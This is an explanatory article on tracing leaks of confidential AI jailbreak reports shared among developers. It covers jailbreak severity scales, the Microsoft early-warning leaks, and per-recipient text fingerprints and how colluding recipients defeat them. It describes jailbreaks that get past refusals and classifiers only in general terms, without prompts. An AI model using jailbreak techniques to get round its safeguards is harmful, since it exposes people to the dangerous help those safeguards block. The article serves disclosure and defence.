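# Tracing a leaked AI jailbreak report to the developer that leaked it: per-recipient fingerprints, collusion and paraphrase

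## How AI developers share unpublished jailbreaks, and what counts as a leak

Traitor tracing means finding out which authorised holder of a secret leaked it. The usual method is to give each holder a slightly different copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to whoever received it. Cryptographers have worked on this since the 1990s, mostly for pay television, software and films. AI developers now send one another confidential reports about jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards. If one of these reports leaked, traitor tracing might help the developers find out whose copy it was.

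### What a jailbreak report contains

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. Many also run classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor the exchange and block what the model should not answer. In a typical jailbreak, the attacker surrounds a forbidden request with extra text that tricks the system into answering, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same extra text works for many different requests.

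A jailbreak report has no standard form, but it has to let another company reproduce the jailbreak. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) compares twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and finds that they ask for very different things. Its own form has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. A useful report usually includes a description of the technique, the prompts, and some of the model's answers as proof. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the example of an email about a universal jailbreak that Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, sent to the developer xAI in October 2025. He received only an automated reply. His email included screenshots of several harmful responses, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building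 a chemical weapon.

Recipients probably need the prompts most. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, note that some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, which a summary would not supply. The prompts are also the part that an attacker could use immediately.

Developers have good reason to share unpublished jailbreaks before anyone has a fix, because an attack that succeeds on one model will often succeed on others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a reporter would often ideally notify a dozen or more organisations. A developer that kept quiet until it had repaired its own model would leave the others unknowingly exposed, but publishing the technique would also give it to attackers. Software security has long used a compromise called an embargo, a period of typically a few months in which recipients may fix the flaw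 but not disclose it.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The best-documented channel for sharing unpublished jailbreaks belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit launched in July 2023. In March 2025 all six member firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, and the Forum's first example of these is jailbreaks. It also covers threats, meaning attempts to manipulate frontier models or gain unauthorised access to them, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon.

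A firm may use what it receives only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine:

- detecting threats
- developing models more safely, for instance by generating synthetic training data that closes a known gap
- planning for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
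- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring for misuse
- looking for the same weakness in the firm's own systems

Nearly all the uses on this list involve making further copies, which could also leak. A jailbreak that arrives as one document may soon be in a training set, a red-team exercise and a classifier's test suite, each run by a different team. The list doesn't mention passing material to outsiders. The closest entry is safety research, which includes enabling "independent capability and safety evaluations". A recipient might read that as permission to brief an outside evaluator, but the company that supplied the jailbreak might disagree.

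According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had used the channel by February 2026 to exchange whole "jailbreak repositories" and other security information. The number and size of the repositories are not public, nor is whether every member receives everything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it.

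The circle is about to grow. The February update announced a pilot with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier AI developers, and the May 2026 brief added that the Forum was exploring "appropriate information sharing" with governments. There are legal obstacles. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director told a committee of the US Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows them to share, and on when information they voluntarily give an agency might become public.

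Trust is the other constraint. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear that it will put them at a competitive disadvantage or expose them to regulators and lawsuits. One unexplained leak or wrong accusation could have that effect on a group of six direct competitors.

### Proposals that would widen the circle

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue for an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports year-round from users and outside researchers and grade them on a common scale. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund that the developers supply, and release statistics on how long the fixes took. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has brokered reports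 of software flaws between finders and vendors since 1988. Such a body is attractive for tracing because all the copies would leave from one place and the sender would not compete with the recipients.

A more modest system already exists in FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that Zhu and colleagues released in July 2026. A reporter fills in one form, and the tool prepares a single machine-readable report for developers, security agencies and public incident databases. It is still a demonstration, and only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports directly. One route sends reports to CERT/CC, where specialists review each one and, if warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected developers, vendors and integrators, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The tool is designed to give every recipient the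 same report, which is efficient, but tracing a leak requires each recipient's copy to be different.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is less developed and less focused on jailbreaks. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a draft for public comment, written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and others. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would notify those affected. The alliance behind it has more than 120 members, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft sets deadlines, such as 72 hours for telling customers. A jailbreak would presumably be reported to SAFE when it contributed to an incident.

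Governments might also become regular recipients. CNAS recommends that two US bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, take in newly reported jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them against models from across the industry and coordinate what other agencies learn. Together, these plans would expand the group from six companies to perhaps dozens of organisations, some of them government agencies. A larger group makes a leak more likely and leaves more suspects when one happens.

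### How a leak changes the danger of a jailbreak

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published in July 2026, is one way to rate the harm. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four axes, including capability gain (how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools), breadth (how many different attack tasks it works on), and ease of weaponization (how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a running attack).

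The remaining axis, discoverability, measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be, receives the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, receives 0. A leak therefore raises a jailbreak's score from 0 towards the maximum, even though the model, the prompt and the safeguards stay the same.

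How much a leak affects the rating depends on the other axes. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, Anthropic's method rates it CJS-0 whether or not it leaks. If it gives expert attackers real help across many tasks, secrecy may be the main reason the rating isn't higher. Anthropic also allows assessors to raise the level when no fix is available in the near term, which could easily be the case for a developer during an embargo.

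The CNAS proposal has a similar axis, called diffusion, but divides the public end more finely by separating published techniques from published prompts. A published prompt is worse because a reader can paste it in without understanding it. The Forum has since proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported in November that the system resembles CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

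### Disclosures that are not leaks

In June 2026, a jailbreak report spread well beyond Amazon, the company that wrote it. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its more restricted Mythos model. Two days later, Amazon called US officials to share its report on how it had jailbroken Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also called officials. On 12 June the government placed both models under export controls, and by that night users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and an authority on vulnerability disclosure, who told Axios that the government's reaction seemed out of line with the report's contents. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 3 July, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable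 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

In this case the report reached outsiders twice, and the source was known both times, so no tracing was needed. It is also unclear whether either company broke a rule. Amazon wrote the report, and the public accounts do not show that it was shared through the Forum's channel. Anthropic asked an expert to judge a claim about its own product, which looks much like the vulnerability assessment that the Forum permits, although the Forum's list does not mention showing material to outsiders.

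The terms also vary between channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe two programmes at Anthropic alone. In its bounty programme for jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, participants may not disclose a jailbreak without express consent, even after it has been fixed. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks lets anyone submit without signing a confidentiality agreement, and submitters may tell other affected vendors. Emailing a jailbreak to a rival developer could therefore breach the first programme's terms but not the second's.

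A leak is therefore a disclosure to someone, or at a time, not allowed by the terms the recipient accepted. It may be deliberate or careless, or an intruder may have taken the document from the recipient's computers. Some disclosures that look like leaks do not involve a recipient, because the researcher who found the jailbreak, or anyone who discovered it independently, can disclose it without having received a copy.

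### Four forms of leak

Leaks also differ in how much of the original document gets out. In the simplest case, somebody forwards the file itself to a journalist or uploads it to a website, which exposes its wording, its layout and any embedded data.

Somebody might also copy only an excerpt, such as three paragraphs pasted into a chat or a screenshot of one page. The excerpt keeps its original wording but leaves out the rest of the document and, in most cases, the embedded data.

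A more careful leaker rewords the report, by hand or with a language model. The new version may keep none of the original phrasing, but it still describes how the technique works, which models it affects, and perhaps some of the test results.

Finally, the working attack may leak without the report. A prompt might appear on a forum, or a developer might notice strangers using it, with nothing to show that a confidential report existed.

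Any of these could make the technique public, and all would then receive the same full score on Anthropic's discoverability axis, but they differ greatly as evidence. With the file, an investigator can examine everything that was in the recipient's copy, while the bare prompt is only a few lines of text that may be identical in every copy. Although a ready-made prompt provides so little evidence, CNAS places it at the most dangerous end of its diffusion axis.

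### Marks and codewords

The distributor is whoever prepares the copies of a report and sends them out. This might be the developer that discovered the jailbreak, the Forum, or a clearinghouse of the kind Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. Each organisation that gets a copy is a recipient. When one of the Forum's six members distributes a report to the others, there are only five recipients to tell apart.

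To tell the copies apart, the distributor picks places in the report where they can differ without misleading anyone. Each place is a mark, and it usually has two versions, written 0 and 1. Version 0 might read "the attack works in most trials", and version 1 "the attack works in the majority of trials". The full string of marks in a recipient's copy is that recipient's codeword. With four marks, one company's codeword might be 0110 and another's 1010. A leaked copy with the wordings for 0110 matches the one sent to the first company.

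No public document appears to describe this kind of marking in any of the channels above. The Frontier Model Forum refers to "legal and technical infrastructure" for confidential exchange without explaining the technical part, and the published descriptions of the clearinghouse, FLARE-AI and SAFE do not discuss how to trace a leak. This is weak evidence about what happens in private, because a distributor that marked its copies might prefer not to advertise it. Without public examples, the case for marking jailbreak reports is an inference from other fields: the mathematics of fingerprinting codes, experiments on watermarked text, and the experience of software companies such as Microsoft, whose early-warning programme for security flaws has also had leaks.

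## What two leaks from Microsoft's early-warning programme revealed about their source

The closest precedent for sharing unpublished jailbreaks is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security firms details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the public gets the patch. In 2012, attack code built from this confidential material appeared on a Chinese website, and Microsoft eventually named the partner it held responsible. In 2025, hackers began attacking SharePoint servers the day before a patch came out, and many people suspected another leak. As of December 2026, Microsoft does not appear to have publicly blamed any firm for the suspected leak.

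### How the programme works

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. An attacker can compare the patched software with the old version, work out the flaw, and attack anyone who hasn't updated yet. Microsoft started its early-warning programme, MAPP, in 2008 because these attacks were becoming more common, according to *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* (Burt, 2012). Until then, makers of antivirus software and other defences had to analyse the same patches with no head start over the attackers.

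In 2012 Microsoft sent partners a technical write-up of each flaw, steps for recognising a file or network message that would trigger it, and signs that an attack had taken place. It also sent proof-of-concept files, which trigger the flaw but do nothing else malicious. Defenders can use these files to check that their products detect the attack, but criminals can use them as a starting point for a real one. Example prompts in a jailbreak report are useful and dangerous for much the same reasons.

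MAPP is far larger than the Frontier Model Forum, which has six members. MAPP had 79 partners in March 2012, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft blames security info sharing program for attack code leak*, and 81 in April 2021, according to TechCentral's *Microsoft may revamp bug disclosures after suspected leak* (2021).

Every partner signs a non-disclosure agreement. Under Microsoft's current FAQ for partners, they must also sell products that protect Microsoft's customers, not sell attack tools, show that they can keep the data safe, and declare any obligation to report vulnerabilities to third parties. Partners' head start was about 24 hours in March 2012, and by 2025 the first notices went out two weeks ahead. The FAQ now lists head starts of 6 hours, 24 hours or five days, depending on the partner's tier, but gives no figure for a further, invitation-only tier.

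### The Remote Desktop leak of 2012

In May 2011 Luigi Auriemma, an Italian security researcher, found a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer over a network. He sold it to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's maker. ZDI told Microsoft in August. Microsoft released the patch, MS12-020, on 13 March 2012, and working attack code was on a Chinese download site the same day, according to a Threatpost report republished by Vulners. The code could crash a computer but not take control of it. Microsoft learned of the code on 15 March, according to *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012).

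The timing was suspicious but did not prove a leak, because a fast attacker might have worked backwards from the patch. The better evidence was a network packet (a small block of data sent to the target computer) that Auriemma had edited by hand to demonstrate the flaw. He found that exact packet in the Chinese program, and somebody analysing the patch would have been very unlikely to produce the same one. Computerwoche reported that ZDI's Aaron Portnoy confirmed the match, although this kept his own organisation among the suspects.

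The program also contained debugging text, including the string "MSRC11678". Auriemma took this as a clear reference to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws. He noted that the program dated from November 2011, three months after ZDI had contacted Microsoft. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft slams Windows exploit code disclosure*, he concluded that Microsoft had written the program for internal tests and that it had probably leaked on its way to MAPP partners. The string looks like a case number, but Microsoft did not mention it in its public statements. On its own, the string would be weaker evidence than the packet, since anyone can type a short label into a program.

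Microsoft soon supported part of Auriemma's theory. Wee, a director at the company, wrote that details of the code appeared to match what Microsoft had shared with MAPP partners.

A second Threatpost report, also republished by Vulners, considered five possible sources: a careless partner, a rogue employee at a partner, somebody at ZDI or Microsoft, and an intruder in Microsoft's systems. The November date made a leak from ZDI unlikely, but no public evidence pointed to one MAPP partner over another.

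On 3 May Microsoft named Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese maker of firewalls and intrusion-prevention systems. In *MAPP Update*, Wee (2012) announced that Microsoft's investigation had found that DPTech had breached its non-disclosure agreement, and that Microsoft had removed the company from MAPP. Microsoft refused to explain how it had identified DPTech or what DPTech had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. HD Moore, creator of the widely used attack-testing toolkit Metasploit, told the site he was somewhat surprised that Microsoft had found the source at all.

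Microsoft might have traced the leak through small differences hidden in the partners' copies, or through download logs, a tip-off or a confession. The public record doesn't favour any of these, so the DPTech case shows that a company can trace a leak to one partner out of 79, but not that it can do so by marking copies.

### Identifying the channel and identifying the recipient

The later a clue entered the document, the more it narrows the search. Auriemma's packet was there from the start, so it would be in the copies held by ZDI, Microsoft and the partners. The "MSRC11678" string was added later, at Microsoft, so it pointed only to Microsoft and those downstream of it. SecurityWeek reported that such markers led the security industry to conclude that somebody within MAPP was responsible. If every partner had received the same file, nobody could have used the markers to identify which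 partner it was.

To identify the leaking partner from the file alone, Microsoft would have needed to mark each partner's copy differently when sending it out. A mark common to all copies would show only that the file came through the programme.

The same would be true of a jailbreak report. Suppose a developer builds its example prompt around an invented town and sends the same prompt to the Forum's five other members. If strangers later use a prompt that mentions the town, they probably didn't discover the jailbreak independently. Without such a marker, the developer might waste months investigating a leak that never happened. But the town's name wouldn't help the developer identify which of the five recipients leaked the prompt, or even rule out its own staff.

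### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, and the 2025 attacks hit organisations that run it on their own servers. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated the two original flaws in May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking event in Berlin, according to BornCity. Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, which cites Reuters. Microsoft released the patches on 8 July.

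By then the attacks had started. Microsoft (2025) traced the earliest attempts to 7 July. Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors* reported that the security firm Check Point also saw attempts that day, against a major Western government. Microsoft attributed the attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group, probably also based in China, that later used the flaws to spread ransomware. The Chinese government denied involvement.

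Dustin Childs, ZDI's head of threat awareness, told The Register that "a leak happened here somewhere," in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*. He was struck that the attackers had an exploit the day before the patch, and that it also bypassed the patch. Childs suspected MAPP, whose first notice goes out two weeks before each release, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. He also noted that Microsoft had sent partners no guidance on two related flaws that emerged later in July. He thought Microsoft might have stopped trusting the channel, or might have been too busy fixing the software.

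Others thought the attackers might not have needed a leak. Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable said that one researcher, Soroush Dalili, had used Google's Gemini model to help reproduce the attack, and that the hackers could have done something similar. AI models have since become much better at this kind of work, so independent discovery will be harder to rule out in future cases. Some people outside MAPP had also known about the flaws since May, and any of them could have leaked the details.

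The evidence was thinner in 2025 than in 2012, when Auriemma could examine a program and recognised material in it. Microsoft's published analysis in 2025 described malicious requests and scripts on the victims' servers but did not report finding any text or code from a MAPP notice, so the public argument relied mostly on dates.

### Why the dates did not single out a partner

The timing suggests a leak. More than a month passed after the Berlin demonstration without any known attacks. They then began within two weeks of the first MAPP notice, on the same day as the last one. But MAPP sends notices before every monthly release. If the first notice always goes out two weeks ahead, any attack in the two weeks before a patch will follow a notice, whether or not anybody leaked it.

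Even if the dates persuade an investigator that the leak came through MAPP, they don't help distinguish between partners who all learned of the flaw on the same day. Suppose the investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that one of 80 partners leaked, with each equally likely to be the source. Each partner then has a 0.625% chance of being the leaker. If the timing of the attacks raises the chance of a MAPP leak to 90%, each partner's chance rises to 1.125%, and all 80 remain equally likely to be the source.

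The timing is equally likely whichever partner leaked, so it cannot change the relative odds between them. In 2025 the attackers' apparent nationality may have changed those odds, since about a dozen of MAPP's members were Chinese, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. That justifies looking at those companies more closely, but it isn't evidence that any particular one leaked, and Chinese hackers could also have stolen the notice from a partner elsewhere.

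Staggered notices would help a little in identifying the source of a leak. Under the tiers in Microsoft's current FAQ, some partners learn of a flaw five days before the patch and others 24 or six hours before. If attacks began three days before the patch, the later tiers could not have been the source, but attacks that began an hour before it would leave every tier under suspicion. The public accounts of the 2025 case do not show whether every partner received all three notices, so outsiders cannot apply this rough test.

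A Forum developer would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If it sent a jailbreak to five companies on Monday and the technique appeared online on Thursday, it might suspect a leak, but it would have no reason to suspect one company over another. It could send the report to one company at a time, a few days apart, and watch for a leak after each delivery. But this would leave the last company exposed for weeks, and a leaker could still avoid being identified by waiting until others had the report.

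### Sending some partners less detail

Microsoft responded by restricting access for all partners in countries that require firms to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. It did so in July 2025, after investigating whether a leak had led to the attacks, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). The change became public on 20 August, as FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) noted. These partners now get general written descriptions instead of proof-of-concept code, according to Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. According to early reports, the descriptions would arrive at the same time as the patches, but under the current FAQ they are due six hours before.

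This approach does not require Microsoft to know who leaked. It also addresses a risk that tracing would not, because a firm that gives its government a flaw under a legal duty may not consider that a leak. But innocent firms lose access along with any guilty one. Most of MAPP's partners are outside China and may still receive the code, so the policy would not prevent a leak from one of them.

It also makes the affected firms' customers less safe, though how much is hard to say. The only available figure is old and comes from Microsoft itself. Microsoft (2009) reported that MAPP had cut the time the security firm Sourcefire needed to build a detection from about eight hours to two. At those speeds, a firm with full details and a six-hour head start would finish four hours before the patch came out. A firm with no details would have to start from the patch and would finish about eight hours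 after its release, while attackers studied the same patch. A firm with a general description would presumably finish somewhere in between.

Withholding detail might harm AI developers more, because some defences need example prompts that a summary leaves out. Without the prompts, a developer might also struggle to check whether its own models were vulnerable. A leaked summary could still help the people who received it, particularly if an AI model can turn a general description into a working attack.

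Giving firms different levels of detail also helps with tracing. If MAPP's proof-of-concept code leaked today, the firms that received only written descriptions would be unlikely sources. Dozens of others would remain, and an investigator could tell them apart only if their copies differed. The copies may already differ, because according to Windows Central, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company takes steps "both known and confidential" to prevent misuse.

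## Giving each recipient a slightly different copy

Sending each recipient a slightly different copy is known as a canary trap. The name comes from Tom Clancy's novel *Patriot Games* (1987), but intelligence agencies were already using the method. Amiri (2010), in *Fingerprinting Codes*, repeats a story that in the 1980s Margaret Thatcher ordered officials to program word processors to hide a key in the word spacing of documents, to trace leaks by her cabinet members. Amiri doesn't mention whether this identified any leakers.

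A canary trap works best against a single leaker who copies the text unchanged. It is much less reliable if the leaker rewords the text or works with another recipient.

### Making six copies of a notice

Suppose a distributor wants to send this invented notice to six recipients, A to F:

The museum will close its lift on Monday for repairs. The engineers expect to finish by noon. Visitors who need help with the stairs should ask at the front desk, and staff will show them another route. The café and the shop will stay open.

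The distributor picks five marks:

| Mark | Version 0 | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | close its lift | shut its lift |
| 2 | by noon | by midday |
| 3 | need help | require help |
| 4 | another route | a different route |
| 5 | The café and the shop | The shop and the café |

Each recipient then gets a different combination:

| Recipient | Codeword |
|---|---|
| A | 01000 |
| B | 10001 |
| C | 11010 |
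| D | 00011 |
| E | 10100 |
| F | 01101 |

A few days later, part of the notice appears on a website:

Visitors who need help with the stairs should ask at the front desk, and staff will show them a different route. The shop and the café will stay open.

This excerpt contains only the last three marks. "Need help" is version 0, and "a different route" and "The shop and the café" are both version 1. Only D's codeword ends in 011, so the excerpt matches D's copy.

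A different excerpt might not have narrowed the leak to one recipient. If the website had published only the first two sentences, with "shut its lift" and "by noon", the pattern would have been 10. B's and E's codewords both start with 10, so the distributor could have ruled out the other four recipients but could not have chosen between B and E.

### How many marks six recipients need

Three two-way marks can form eight patterns (2 × 2 × 2), enough to give six recipients different codewords. But if an excerpt omits even one mark, only four patterns remain, so some recipients must share a pattern.

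Three marks are also weak evidence that the leak came from a recipient. Suppose an intruder steals an early draft from the distributor's own computers. The draft has some wording in each of the three places, and six of the eight possible patterns are assigned to recipients. If the distributor assigned the codewords at random, there is a 75% chance that the stolen draft will match an innocent recipient's copy in all three places.

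More marks make this kind of accident unlikely. Suppose the distributor uses 13 marks and tosses a coin for each mark in each copy. The chance that a given recipient's codeword matches the draft is 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192, so the chance that any of the six codewords matches is at most 6/8192, or about 0.07%. With 12 marks it would be about 0.15%, so 13 is the smallest number that keeps it below 0.1%. These figures hold even though the draft's words probably weren't chosen at random, because the coin tosses were random and independent of the draft. The chance that two of the six recipients get identical codewords is about 0.2%. If that happens, the distributor can toss the coins again before sending anything.

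Excerpts weaken the evidence. If a recipient leaks a passage containing ten of the 13 marks, each of the five innocent recipients has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. The chance that at least one of them does is about 0.5%. It rises quickly as the excerpt gets shorter:

| Marks in the excerpt | Chance that at least one of five innocent recipients matches |
|---|---|
| 13 | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
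| 7 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 3 | 49% |

If the leaker copied the text unchanged, the leaker's codeword will match too, so an accidental match with an innocent recipient produces a tie. The distributor can see the tie by checking all six codewords and should then hold off on accusing either recipient. A leak from outside the six recipients is more dangerous, because an innocent recipient could be the only match.

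To be fairly sure that any three-paragraph excerpt contains ten marks, the distributor would need three or four marks in every paragraph. A report of several pages would then need far more than 13. This is probably manageable for ordinary prose, though somebody has to check that each alternative means the same thing.

The distributor can also choose codewords that differ in more places than coin tosses would usually produce. With 13 marks, six recipients can have codewords that all differ from one another in at least seven places, so an excerpt that preserves any seven marks will match only one of them. To keep the protection against accidental matches with outside text, the distributor can toss a coin for each mark and, on heads, swap versions 0 and 1 in every copy. This doesn't change where the copies differ.

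### Where a mark can go

All these calculations assume the marks survive the leak, which depends on where they are and how the leaker copies the text. The table below assumes the leaker isn't trying to remove them.

| Kind of mark | Copy and paste | Screenshot | Retyping | Conversion to plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of lines and words | No | Yes, if sharp enough | No | No |
| One or two spaces between sentences | Usually | Usually | No | Usually |
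| Invisible or look-alike characters | Usually | No | No | Sometimes |
| Curly or straight apostrophes | Usually | Yes, if sharp enough | Unlikely | Sometimes |
| Synonyms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of items | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the 1990s Brassil and colleagues developed a way to hide information by moving lines slightly up or down, or words slightly left or right. An investigator reads the marks by measuring the page. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works only on text in image form, such as a scan or a PDF, because the text itself doesn't change. A screenshot of a page may preserve the shifts, but pasting the words into an email removes them.

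Extra spaces are more durable because they are ordinary characters, although web pages usually display two spaces as one. Other methods use Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, because it includes several kinds of space that look alike and some letters that look nearly identical to other characters. A distributor can replace a capital C with Unicode's separate character for the Roman numeral 100. A reader won't notice, and the substitute usually survives copying and pasting. But a screenshot captures only the shape, and software that cleans up text may turn the substitute back into an ordinary C. Xu and colleagues call these methods inherently fragile and note that the marks are fairly easy to forge. A forged mark could make an innocent recipient look guilty.

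Retyping a document removes spacing marks and look-alike characters, according to The Intercept's 2022 advice on how to avoid being traced. It probably also removes differences between curly and straight apostrophes, because the typist's software determines which kind appears. A comma that appears in only some copies is more likely to survive, because a careful typist will reproduce it.

Changes to the wording survive all four kinds of copying, but interchangeable words are hard to find. Xu and colleagues warn that many synonym methods ignore the context and can make the text clumsy or change its meaning. One of the better methods they describe uses a language model to find places in a sentence where a substitution is safe and the investigator can later find the mark again. A distributor with only a few pages to mark could choose the substitutions by hand.

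Reordering words is often safer than replacing them. Changing "the café and the shop" to "the shop and the café" doesn't affect anything important, and neither does moving an adverb to the start of a sentence. But the order of the steps in a jailbreak may be essential, so a distributor should reorder a list only if its order doesn't matter, such as a list of the models tested.

In a jailbreak report, the best places for marks seem to be the wording and order of the explanatory text. Marking the example prompts is riskier, because a model may respond differently if a single word changes or a letter is swapped for one that looks identical to a human. A recipient might then find that an attack failed on its model when the original prompt would have worked. Unicode marks might still be worth including in the explanatory text as a second copy of the codeword, since they take little effort to add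 and software can read them immediately if somebody leaks the file itself. If the Unicode codeword didn't match the one in the wording, the distributor would have reason to suspect tampering.

### What happened when people tried it

Genius, a website for annotated song lyrics, suspected Google of copying its text, so it mixed straight and curly apostrophes in its lyrics to spell "red handed" in Morse code. Genius alleged that it had found over 100 cases in which Google passed off Genius's content as its own, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *It's a rap* (2019).

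The pattern is strong evidence that the text came from Genius. "Red handed" takes 22 dots and dashes in Morse code, so if each apostrophe were equally likely to be straight or curly, the chance of getting that sequence would be about one in four million. But the pattern doesn't show who copied the text. Google licensed lyrics from other companies, and Gizmodo reported that Genius later sued, alleging that one of them, LyricFind, had taken lyrics from its pages and that Google had displayed them. Genius had also used the same sequence in every song, according to an article quoted in Language Log's *Morse code in straight vs. curly quotes*. Since every visitor saw the same marks, the marks could identify the source of the text but not the recipient, much like the hand-edited packet in the 2012 Microsoft leak.

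Tesla provides the most famous example of marking each copy differently, but the evidence that it worked is poor. In 2008 the blog Valleywag published a letter from an insider who wrote that Tesla had only about $9 million in cash. An employee apologised four days later. According to NDTV, Elon Musk said on Twitter in October 2022 that Tesla had caught the leaker by sending everyone what looked like the same email, with one or two spaces between sentences forming a "binary signature".

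The Intercept calculates that nine such marks would give 512 versions, enough for Tesla's staff of under 400. But it also found two other accounts of how Tesla caught the leaker. In Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography, Musk retyped the letter, printed it and searched the printer logs for a document of similar size. The Sunday Times and Gawker reported that the investigation involved human fingerprints on a printout left near a copier. Tesla would have needed no more than one of these methods to catch the leaker, and the only source for the spaces is Musk's recollection 14 years later.

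Tesla reportedly tried again in 2009, this time by varying the wording. Some employees received an email with "I am" where others had "I'm". Gawker reported that the company's general counsel then forwarded his own copy to the whole staff, apparently by accident. Employees could now compare his copy with theirs, or leak his copy so that the wording would implicate him.

A case from Alberta in 2026 is much better documented. Elections Alberta, which runs the Canadian province's elections, gives political parties copies of a list of 2.9 million voters. It adds features to each copy that identify the recipient, according to its *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026). The agency's lawyer told a court that these include fake names, Global News reported. In April a separatist group called the Centurion Project put a searchable database of voters online. After an anonymous tip, investigators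 searched it for the fake names and matched them to the copy the Republican Party of Alberta had legally received in 2025. Three days after the tip, a judge ordered the group to take the database down.

The fake names showed which copy had leaked, but not how it had left the party. The lawyer told the judge that the agency did not yet know whether a party representative had handed the list over or someone had picked it up from a desk. The Centurion Project said a third party had supplied its data. The investigation was still open in November, according to Global News' *Alberta proposes new limits, penalties for provincial voter list after privacy breach* (2026).

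After the leak, Elections Alberta began checking incoming petitions for the fake names, because a fake voter's signature would suggest that somebody had used the leaked list (Elections Alberta, *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer*, 2026).

Fake entries suit a voter list because there are millions of real ones and an invented voter does little harm. They also survive retyping and conversion to another format. A jailbreak report is far shorter, and its recipients need to rely on everything in it. An invented test result could send engineers looking for a flaw that doesn't exist.

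### When two recipients compare copies

The forwarded email at Tesla exposed the main weakness of a canary trap. A recipient with one copy can only guess where the marks are, but two recipients can compare their copies and see every place where they differ. Marks that are the same in both copies stay hidden, as Amiri notes. With random codewords, two recipients would find about half the marks on average.

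In the museum example, D and E would find four of the five. They would miss only "by noon", which appears in both their copies. They could then combine E's "shut its lift" and "another route" with D's "need help" and "The shop and the café". The resulting copy would have the codeword 10001, which is B's, although B had nothing to do with the leak.

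## Codes that still work when recipients combine their copies

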